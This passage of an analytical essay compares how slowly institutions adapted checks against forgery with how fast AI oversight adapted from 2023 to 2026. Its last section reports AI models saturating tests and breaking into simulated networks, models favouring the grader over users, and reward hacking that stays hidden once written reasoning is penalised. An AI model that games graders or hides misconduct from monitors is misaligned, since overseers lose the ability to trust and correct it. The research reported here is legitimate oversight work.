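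But one successful investigation doesn't show that institutions kept the total low. Campaigns may have used few deepfakes because a misleading caption on a real photograph is easier to produce and works as well, an explanation closer to Simon and Altay's. The count of 215 also can't include fakes that stayed in private messages. Wilde's argument is stronger as advice about where to spend effort than as an explanation of why the 2024 total was low.

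Institutions can also be too slow to correct a forgery before people vote. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the September 2023 election, during a legally required silence period when the media had to limit their political coverage. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was why.

The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, agrees that the worst predictions for 2024 did not come true, but finds that deepfakes are wearing down trust in elections and expects larger effects. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* accepts that institutions are the real backstop but raises the concern that they are weakening. People who distrust an institution have no reason to believe the certificates of authenticity it issues.

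That problem is worst where institutions were already weak. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studies public reactions during the war in Sudan, where propaganda is heavy and people have few trusted bodies to turn to. It examines both actual deepfakes and recordings that people merely allege to be fake. New Hampshire's voters could rely on an attorney general and a telephone company's records to settle the matter, but most Sudanese have neither.

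## How long the lags were

Eighteen of the cases, from English coins to AI-written essays, have enough dates to compare. Some of those dates are debatable, so the comparison needs a few rules:

- The count starts when the technique became usable. Nobody knows that date for clipped coins, copied card stripes or altered American banknotes. These four lags (marked with a star) start later, when a better check existed or the first counterfeit detector came out, so they are too short.
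- Recognition is the first time a responsible body acted on the problem or described it in writing.
- If there is no record of a decision, the issue of the first new note stands in for it. This makes the decision lag look longer and the rollout lag shorter.
- General use means most of the sector, not the first member to act. For banknotes, it means the issuer has replaced every denomination. If the date is a range, the later end counts.
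- Unfinished cases run to December 2026 and have a "≥" sign.

The lags are in years, rounded from months where the months are known.

| Case | Usable | Recognised | Committed | General use | Old kind refused | Recognition / decision / rollout | Whole lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-struck coins, England* | 1561 | earlier | early 1660s | early 1660s | 1696 | – / 100 / 0 | 100 |
| £1 notes, England | 1797 | 1797 | 1819 | 1821 | 1821 | 0 / 22 / 2 | 24 |
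| State banknotes, US* | 1805 | by 1805 | 1863 | c. 1865 | c. 1865 | – / 58 / 2 | 60 |
| Polymer notes, Australia | 1966 | 1966 | by 1988 | 1996 | – | 0 / 22 / 8 | 30 |
| Redesigned dollars | 1989 | 1983 | by 1996 | 2000 | never | −6 / 13 / 4 | 11 |
| Journal images | 1990 | 2002 | varies | not yet | – | 12 / – / – | ≥36 |
| Brokers' bank statements, US | c. 1992 | 2012 | 2012 | 2013 | 2013 | 20 / 0 / 1 | 21 |
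| Chip cards, Britain* | 1996 | by 1996 | 2002 | 2006 | – | – / 6 / 4 | 10 |
| Chip cards, US* | 1996 | by 1996 | 2011 | by 2022 | not yet | – / 15 / 11 | 26 |
| MD5 certificates | 2008 | 2008 | 2009 | 2014 | 2014 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 5 |
| Certificate logging | 2011 | 2011 | 2013 | 2018 | c. 2021 | 0 / 2 / 5 | 7 |
| Passport photographs, Germany | 2014 | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | by 2035 | 6 / 1 / 4 | 11 |
| Passport photographs, Britain and US | 2014 | – | not yet | not yet | – | – | ≥12 |
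| SHA-1 certificates | 2017 | 2006 | 2014 | 2017 | 2017 | −11 / 8 / 3 | 0 |
| Deepfakes in US federal courts | 2017 | 2023 | not yet | not yet | – | 6 / ≥3 / – | ≥9 |
| Marks on AI-made media | 2017 | – | 2024 | not yet | – | – / – / ≥2 | ≥9 |
| Remote identity checks | c. 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | not yet | – | 2 / 1 / ≥1 | ≥4 |
| University essays | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | not yet | – | 0 / 0 / ≥4 | ≥4 |

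The table counts the Bank of England's withdrawal of its £1 note as a remedy, which is generous because the Bank never found a better check for the note. Including the federal courts is also generous, since they may not belong in the table if Cheng is right that their old rules were adequate. The table omits the McKesson fraud because it has no clear start or finish, and post-quantum cryptography because nobody can yet carry out the attack it guards against.

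### The typical lag

The twelve finished cases had lags of 0 to 100 years, with a median of 16. Leaving out the unfinished cases biases the median downwards, because slow cases are more likely to be unfinished. If all six unfinished cases ended today, the median of all eighteen would be 11 years, and if none ever ended, it would be 28. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted, gives a median of 24 years.

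Changing the start date affects the median less than some individual lags. Counting from the first demonstration or the first machines on sale adds ten years to the lag for coins, four for the dollar, five for MD5 and twelve for SHA-1, but raises the median for finished cases only from 16 to 18 years. Counting from the first recorded harm lowers it to between 10 and 11, mainly because the brokers' lag falls from 21 years to seven months. Dropping the four starred cases gives a median of 11.

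The separate parts of the lag have these medians:

| Part of the lag | Cases with a figure | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 12 | 0 years | −11 to 20 |
| Decision | 14 | 7 years | 0 to 100 |
| Rollout | 12 | 4 years | 0 to 11 |

The legacy tail varies too much for a median to be useful. It lasted more than thirty years for hammered coins and has no end date for old dollars, but an issuer can make it short. Chinese government notes of the eleventh century expired after two years, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Britain replaced its round £1 coin in March 2017, after finding that 2–3% of these coins were counterfeit, and ended the old coin's legal tender status that October.

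### How much of the delay came after recognition

Most of the lag came after recognition. In the eight finished cases with a known recognition lag, forgery beat the old check for a total of 109 years. Only 26 of those years came before recognition, and 20 of the 26 belong to a single case, the forged brokers' statements.

The result depends on whose recognition counts. For journal images, the table dates recognition to 2002, when the first journal began checking them. If it used Bik's 2016 survey instead, 26 of the 36 years would fall before recognition.

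The table also has a bias that more careful dating can't fix, because it can include only forgeries that have been discovered. In 2011 nobody could have listed Peregrine, although Wasendorf had been forging statements for nearly twenty years. Other forgeries with very long recognition lags may be going on now, so the claim that most delay follows recognition is well supported only for forgeries that somebody eventually noticed.

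### Whether the lags have shortened

The four cases that began before 1980 took between 24 and 100 years, while the eight finished cases since then took between 0 and 26. This comparison may overstate the improvement because it leaves out slow recent cases that haven't finished. A technique that appeared in 2014, for example, can't yet have a finished lag of more than twelve years.

A fairer test uses only the cases that began by 2014 and counts how many finished within twelve years. None of the four early cases did, compared with five of the nine later ones. If the period made no difference, all four early cases would still be among the slow ones about one time in ten. Two of the five fast cases are website certificates, which browser makers can reject with a software update. Excluding those two, three of the seven later cases finished within twelve years, and the probability that all four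 early cases would be slow by chance rises to about one in five. The lags have probably shortened, but these cases are weak evidence for it.

The Reserve Bank of Australia says that issuers now replace their notes more often, but it doesn't list dates to support this, and the gaps between US dollar redesigns are getting longer. The second redesign came 5 to 17 years after the first, depending on the note, with a median of 7. The third is planned for 20 to 27 years after the second, with a median of 24. Other issuers may well have sped up, since the printing company De La Rue says it produces new designs for about 40 countries a year. But an issuer that replaces its notes more often isn't necessarily quicker to respond to a new kind of forgery.

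### How fast ordinary technology spreads

There is much better evidence that technologies in general now spread faster. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long 15 technologies, including railways, electricity and the internet, took to reach 166 countries after their invention. The average lag was 47 years and the median 35, while the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45. Technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and lags were already shrinking long before computers.

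These dates are estimates from a model. Comin and Hobijn inferred when a technology arrived in a country from the bend in the curve of its use there. For nearly a third of the country-technology pairs, the method dated adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, so they left those pairs out.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years and a median of 36. The averages ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Some newer technologies also had long lags. Solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell, and electric cars took 37 years from a 1973 prototype. The evidence for very fast recent adoption rests on three generations of mobile network, for which adoption was measured by the number of people within range of a signal,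 whether or not they used it.

Fink and colleagues found that in advanced economies, the lag fell by about 0.7% for each year later a technology was invented, a rate that would halve it in about a century. At that rate, a 24-year lag for a technique invented in 1797 would become about six years for one invented in 2000. The MD5 and logging cases, with lags of five and seven years, fit that estimate well, but American chip cards don't.

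The medians are not directly comparable, so they don't show that verification institutions are quick. The economists' samples include many poor countries, which usually got new technologies later, whereas nearly all the forgery cases come from rich ones. Also, an adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, but an adaptation lag ends only when most people use the new check. For example, chip cards arrived in the United States years before most shops could read them.

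### What eighteen cases can bear

The twelve finished cases aren't a random sample. If they were, we could be about 96% confident that the true median lag is between 7 and 30 years, which is already a wide range.

Famous failures are over-represented. The Bank of England's £1 notes left a large archive because the Bank prosecuted so many people, and a bank that had quietly fixed its notes in 1798 would have left much less. Barbara Geddes described this problem in political science. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, she retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and each time the conclusions changed. Drawing cases at random wouldn't necessarily help, because very small random samples can also be badly unrepresentative, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*.

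Threats that people dealt with in time are especially easy to miss. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. Before 2000, American organisations spent more than $100 billion fixing software that might misread dates in the new year. When little went wrong, some people concluded that the danger had been hype, while officials replied that the work had averted it, according to Scientific American. Among the forgery cases, only SHA-1 has a lag of about zero. Sweden's early switch to official passport photographs isn't in the table because it wasn't a response to morphing. If only five cases with a lag of zero are missing from the record, adding them would cut the median lag for finished cases from 16 years to 10.

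Undetected forgeries bias the figures the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The cases aren't independent either. Image editing and desktop copying caused the dollar, journal and brokers' statement cases. Generative AI caused the last four unfinished cases, from the courts to the universities, and the chip cards, hash functions and passport photographs each account for two rows. The eighteen rows come from roughly ten separate causes, so even the 7-to-30-year range is too narrow.

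### Forecasting from similar cases

Using past lags to predict a new one is a form of reference-class forecasting, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to correct over-optimistic plans. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps for forecasting a project without trying to imagine how it will unfold: find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution.

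While helping to write a school curriculum in Israel, Kahneman learned the value of checking how long similar projects had taken. His colleagues expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

The method has a good record in construction. Britain made it compulsory for large public projects in 2003, and Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Some of that drop comes from setting larger budgets. A £100 million bridge that ends up costing £138 million has overrun by 38%, but if planners had added £31 million to the budget at the start, the overrun would have been 5%. That would have made the forecast much more accurate without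 making the bridge any cheaper. Park also notes a risk that managers spend the extra money because it is there.

Construction forecasters have plenty of past roads and bridges to compare. Flyvbjerg accepts that reference class forecasting can miss unprecedented results, and that a good class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) reserves "reference class" for a large set of close matches and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard the forgery cases are analogies. They can still inform a forecast, but the method's record with bridges doesn't apply to them.

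Choosing the reference class is the hardest part. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky said only to use similar cases, and requiring closer similarity leaves fewer cases. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a rodeo where 990 of the 1,000 attendees hadn't paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there had paid, and so had two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout, so the chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group is used. Roth and Tolbert show that someone making thousands of such predictions can use the cases where two models disagree to find out which is wrong, but this doesn't work for a single prediction.

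The forgery lags have the same problem. The median lag is 5 years for the three certificate cases and 26 years for the seven cases involving coins, banknotes and payment cards. A forecaster who expects a new check to spread like a browser update will predict a lag about a fifth as long as one who expects it to spread like a card terminal. Pooling all the cases hides this difference and doesn't resolve which comparison to use.

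## What made some institutions faster

Eight features might explain why some institutions adapted sooner than others. Pooled reports of fraud and in-house attempts at forgery should help an institution notice that a check has failed. It should then be more likely to act if the party able to fix the problem bears the loss, if a source check is available, or if there is a public scandal. The change should go faster if one gatekeeper can impose it, if the checks are designed to be replaced, or if the institution can recall old objects.

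Twelve finished cases are too few to separate the effects of eight features statistically, especially because the features tend to occur together. Website certificates, for instance, had a few powerful gatekeepers, few issuers and checks that a software update could change. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons within a case, where one feature changed and most of the others didn't, and from research on online crime, data breaches and aviation.

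### Pooled reports

A pattern of fraud can be easier to recognize when one institution collects reports from many victims. The Secret Service noticed the rise of ink-jet counterfeits within months because it collected fakes from the whole country. Biology journals had no such collection, so the scale of their problem was unknown until Bik and colleagues' survey.

Banks risk losing money when the contractors they hire to take down phishing sites don't share reports. These sites imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and each contractor keeps its own list of them. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes a comparison of six months of such lists. Up to 40% of the sites remained unknown to the contractor responsible for removing them, even though someone else knew about them. These gaps put an estimated $330 million a year at risk for 120 banks.

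In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) measured how long fake sites targeting one e-commerce company stayed online. Sites on free web-hosting services lasted about 4 hours on average if the company knew about them and 115 hours if it had missed them. Since the company got sites removed quickly once it knew, most of the extra time was probably recognition lag.

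Pooling information about forgeries did much less to speed up the response. American publishers spent decades listing forged banknotes, and the Bank of England spent decades counting the forgeries that came back to it, before anyone dealt with the cause.

### Accidents and near misses

Aviation has the best-documented system for pooling reports. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

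The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to run a shared reporting system because NASA doesn't investigate or punish pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen months after the crash. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The reports have contributed to several safety rules, but nobody can count the accidents they have prevented.

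Many reports also preceded the collision of 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter hit an airliner near Washington's Reagan airport and 67 people died. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the warnings the FAA had. From late 2021 to the end of 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. An automated system produced 874 reports of possible hazards in the area over three years, but FAA reviewers, who were mostly checking whether somebody had broken a rule, didn't classify any of them as a near collision.

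After a near miss in 2013, the airport's own controllers proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route where the collision later happened, but their superiors didn't adopt the idea. The FAA also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term for hazards on the ground. It restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. About six weeks later, it removed that stretch of the route from its charts, at least eleven years after the controllers' proposal.

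Airlines show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This is good evidence about airlines, but the evidence that regulators also learn faster from accidents comes mostly from individual cases such as Reagan airport.

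What people conclude from an accident also matters. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) found that airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents, though mainly specialist airlines benefited. It argues that varied causes force airlines to look deeper instead of just blaming the pilot. One airline had two accidents in a year, the first because a pilot skipped de-icing and the second because mechanics forgot to replace engine covers. It had to compare the two to notice that its pressure for on-time departures was behind both. The Bank of England may have missed something similar, because each conviction for passing a forged note gave it someone to blame without addressing the note's design.

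ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a European guide to industrial safety, divides learning into five steps: reporting incidents, analysing the reports, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring whether it works. The FAA had the reports but failed at analysing them, and when its controllers did the analysis themselves, it failed at planning a correction.

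### Laws that make people report

Victims of fraud often keep quiet. In *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore points out that banks don't want to frighten customers away from online banking and that other companies fear for their reputation and share price. Voluntary reports can therefore miss most of a problem. When Australia made data breach reporting compulsory, notifications rose by 712% on the previous year, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023).

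It is less clear whether compulsory reporting reduces harm. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared each state's identity-theft reports with those of a weighted mix of other states that had similar earlier trends. The basic laws cut reports by about 3–5%. Laws that also required organisations to notify a state regulator cut them by about 10%, but laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches raised them by about 5%.

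*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. Counting problems may explain part of the disagreement. If a law halves the number of breaches but doubles the share that become public, the number of publicly known breaches stays the same. A warning letter may also prompt people to report identity thefts they would otherwise have missed. The effect is probably real but modest, and Kesari's larger figure for regulators suggests that reports do more good when they reach someone with the power to act.

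### Institutions that forge their own objects

The Bank of England tried to forge its own notes more systematically than any other institution in these cases. Such tests should reveal weaknesses before criminals find them, but they probably slowed the Bank down, because its directors treated each successful copy of a proposed note as a reason to keep the old one.

Outsiders who published their forgeries sometimes had more effect. VeriSign stopped using MD5 for its RapidSSL certificates within hours of the 2008 demonstration. But the Bologna team's morphed portraits were public for almost six years before Germany's interior ministry proposed a change.

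Research on software flaws suggests that publicity speeds up fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw became public, a company that hadn't yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that immediate disclosure brought fixes almost 29 days sooner. That gain is small compared with lags of several years, and publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it.

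### Who bears the loss

A party that can fix a problem has a reason to decide sooner and install the remedy faster if it also pays for the losses. American chip-card terminals are the best test of this among the forgery cases. Shops had little reason to buy them while banks covered counterfeit fraud, and chip payments spread quickly after 2015, when liability for that fraud shifted to shops without chip terminals.

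Moore and Clayton, who studied website removal, also conclude that the motivation of whoever asks for removal matters more than the legal penalties. Phishing sites that a company knew about disappeared within hours, while sites with child sexual abuse images stayed up for 30 days on average, although such images are illegal almost everywhere.

Different procedures probably explain some of that gap. Firms hired by banks contact hosting companies anywhere in the world, while the British hotline for abuse images passes foreign cases to authorities in the relevant country. Inside Britain, the hotline contacts internet providers directly and expects removal within a couple of days.

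A comparison within banking avoids this difficulty. Phishing gangs also run websites to recruit "money mules", people who pass on stolen money, often without realising it is stolen. Banks' contractors could pursue these sites too, but Moore and Anderson report that none did, and the sites lasted two weeks on average. When a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer, the mule often bears the loss. Banks also can't tell which bank a given mule will be used against, so each can leave the work to the others.

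Bearing the loss from forgery isn't enough to make an institution adapt quickly if it doesn't control the remedy. American banks paid for counterfeit card fraud but couldn't make shops buy the terminals needed to stop it. Institutions can also move quickly without bearing the loss. The futures regulators acted within days of Peregrine's collapse, although the missing money belonged to customers.

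### One body that can insist

Some checks are only as reliable as their least careful participant. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with an island where each family builds its own stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Digital certificates had the same weakness, because a forger needed only one authority that still signed with a weak hash function. Moore and Anderson note that adding members makes such a system less reliable, and that security methods that help only after many others adopt them have mostly failed to spread. A gatekeeper solves this by requiring every participant to switch to the stronger method.

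A gatekeeper, meaning one body or a few acting together that can impose a remedy, speeds up the rollout but doesn't necessarily decide quickly. Ten of the twelve finished cases had one, and in those ten the median decision took ten and a half years and the median rollout three and a half. The English mint, the Bank of England and the US Treasury each controlled their own money, yet they let the problem continue for 13 to 100 years before committing to a remedy. Britain and the United States could stop accepting passport photographs supplied by applicants but haven't done so.

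Small systems are also easier to change, which makes the effect of gatekeepers hard to isolate. About a dozen organisations issued nearly all website certificates, while chip cards needed new equipment in millions of shops. But gatekeepers can work in large systems too. The US Congress, for example, taxed state banks' notes out of use.

### A scandal and a remedy that already exists

The fastest decisions all followed a public disaster or embarrassment. The accountants changed their audit rules within a year of the McKesson fraud, and futures regulators adopted electronic confirmation eight days after the Peregrine fraud came to light. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers within about a day.

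In each of these cases the remedy already existed. A scandal had much less effect when people still had to invent the remedy, as with Australia's polymer notes and the compulsory logging of certificates after DigiNotar.

Having a remedy available doesn't by itself make an institution act faster. The English mint was slow to adopt presses, and the American card companies were slow to adopt chips, though both technologies were available. Peregrine's auditors could likewise have found the bank's real address and telephoned at any time in twenty years. Being able to check with the source shortened the decision and the rollout once people knew about the fraud, but it didn't help them notice it.

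Scandals also look more effective than they are, because they tend to follow long neglect. The futures regulators look quick only if measured from Peregrine's exposure, and by then someone else had already developed the remedy. The crash at Reagan airport led to a quick decision about one route, but the rest of the response has been slow. In July 2026, the NTSB chairwoman complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

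A defender who doesn't know where attackers will strike may do best to protect a few things, see what fails and then fix it, according to a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore that Moore and Anderson describe. Waiting for failures makes sense if they are visible and the first losses are small, but Wasendorf's forgeries stayed hidden until the money was gone.

### Replacing checks and recalling old objects

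The three certificate cases involved checks built into software, but their rollout lags of three to five years were about the same as the median of four for all the finished cases. Browser makers could change their own programs quickly, but they had to wait for authorities and website owners to replace certificates. The Bank of England, by contrast, withdrew its £1 notes in two years. The decision to act did come faster in the certificate cases, taking between zero and eight years, perhaps because a mistaken software update is easier to reverse than a mistaken banknote.

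Expiry dates are a more promising part of the design. When certificates expire sooner, fewer old ones remain in use after a change, and for less time, which removes one reason to postpone it. The Chinese notes that expired worked on the same principle.

Recalling old objects also shortens the time they stay in use, and can determine whether a new check is worth having. England's machine-struck coins did little good until Parliament stopped people spending older, clipped coins at face value. American terminals still accepted magnetic stripes, which probably undid much of the benefit of chips in the same way. Recall isn't always needed, since old dollars remain valid and counterfeits are still rare. It can also delay a decision. Mozilla put off rejecting MD5 certificates because many websites still used them.

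### Ranking the features

The ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each feature, which isn't the same as the size of its effect.

| Rank | Feature | Part it shortens | Support | Main counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One gatekeeper can impose a change | Rollout | Strong, from several industries | The mint and the Bank of England delayed anyway |
| 2 | The party able to fix the problem bears the loss | Decision and rollout | Strong, helped by research on phishing | American banks paid for card fraud but moved after British ones |
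| 3 | Old objects can be recalled | Legacy tail | Strong for the tail only | Old dollars are still valid |
| 4 | A public scandal forces action | Decision | Fairly strong if a remedy exists | Australia's forgeries of 1966 |
| 5 | Frauds are reported and pooled | Recognition | Moderate, mostly from outside forgery | The close calls at Reagan airport |
| 6 | A source check is available | Decision and rollout | Moderate | Peregrine's auditors misused one for years |
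| 7 | Checks are designed to be replaced | Decision and legacy tail | Weak | Browsers accepted MD5 for years |
| 8 | The institution tries to forge its own objects | Recognition | Very weak | The Bank of England's engravers |

Gatekeepers come first because the pattern holds for coins, paper money, brokers and certificates. The evidence on who bears the loss comes from a clearer before-and-after comparison, but the only forgery case it includes is American card terminals. The evidence for source checks comes mainly from the futures brokers, with some from McKesson, and the evidence for replaceable checks comes almost entirely from certificates. The Bank of England is the only well-documented example of in-house forgery, and the practice seems to have lengthened the delay there.

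## How quickly AI oversight has adapted so far, 2023 to 2026

A lag that starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't yet be much longer than four years, while the finished historical cases had a median lag of 16 years. Comparing the two makes AI oversight look too fast, because its slow cases are still unfinished. For now, the separate parts of each lag are more useful than the total.

### How long a test lasts

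A test of AI ability can stop working without any cheating. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the marks no longer show which model is stronger. Researchers call such a test saturated.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presented a set of very hard academic questions as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The best model at the time scored 8%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to an unofficial index of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. Tools explain little of the rise, since Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them. If the exam stopped being hard when a model first got more than half of it right, it stayed hard for at most 15 months.

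A refined version of the exam, with 1,000 questions, has since replaced the original. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it in independent testing, so the new version was already becoming less useful as a test.

Tests of hacking ability have lasted even less time. Since 2023, AISI, the UK's AI testing body, has had to move from questions in a chat window to single hacking puzzles and then to "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

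The following month, a newer version of the model finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had already written in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models and that it would build harder ones, so its recognition lag was about zero.

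The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November, and the model broke in on all 12 runs. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

AISI responded in about seven months, far faster than any central bank, but its new test failed the first time anyone used it. If an institution's checks take five months to build and fail on first use, it never has a working check, however quickly it adapts.

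That overstates the failure a little, because the test did separate one generation of models from the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Time and cost can still separate models that all succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The result is also a limited measure of danger, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

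*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that evaluations meant to be hard for years now saturate in months. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Slater sells this kind of testing, but AISI's results are consistent with his account.

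Saturated tests also stay in use. Developers still quote scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* when they launch a model, because a familiar score is easy to compare with last year's.

### Reward hacking

Researchers had described reward hacking in programs that play video games by 2016, years before it became a concern in products. The first clear report of it in a leading language model came in September 2024, when OpenAI's safety report on o1-preview described the model exploiting a fault in the test system to get the answer to a hacking exercise.

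Developers began reporting the problem routinely within about eight months. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that did little except pass the tests, and it included a section measuring the behaviour in its Claude 4 report that May. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". OpenAI published a new set of alignment evaluations with GPT-6 Astra and found that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

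Reporting a problem is different from having a check that stops it. A better score on an alignment test can have two explanations: the model may have learned to aim for what its developers intend, or for whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

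Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader prefers a certain coding style and that its users prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style:

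grader gap = (how often the copy uses the style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (how often the other copy uses it when users like it and the grader doesn't).

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The 50-point gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over users'. If it followed users' preferences instead, the gap would be negative. Teaching a model only that the grader likes a style would show much less, because the model might infer that users like it too.

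Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader scores the results, with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. When the team tested conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model wasn't becoming more obedient to everyone.

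The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The early version's behaviour changed much less with that belief.

The measurement seems sound. Højmark and colleagues tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, and the gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Since the ordinary version also had a gap, a positive gap isn't necessarily alarming. The o3 versions were unfinished, so the results don't give a rate for any model on sale.

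If a developer trains a model against reward hacking and its scores improve, it is hard to tell whether the remedy worked, because the training may have changed the model's aims or only its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models during training. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them the unfinished versions.

### Written reasoning as evidence

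Overseers have been able to inspect models' written reasoning on a large scale since o1-preview came out in September 2024, and researchers found a weakness in this evidence within six months. In March 2025, an OpenAI team reported that if a developer penalises a model for writing about misconduct in its reasoning, the model can learn to stop writing about it while continuing to misbehave. In July 2025, researchers from several companies jointly warned that this kind of evidence was fragile.

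It happened at Google anyway, by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's longer report:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | down 61% |
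| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning | 11.2% to 36.4% |

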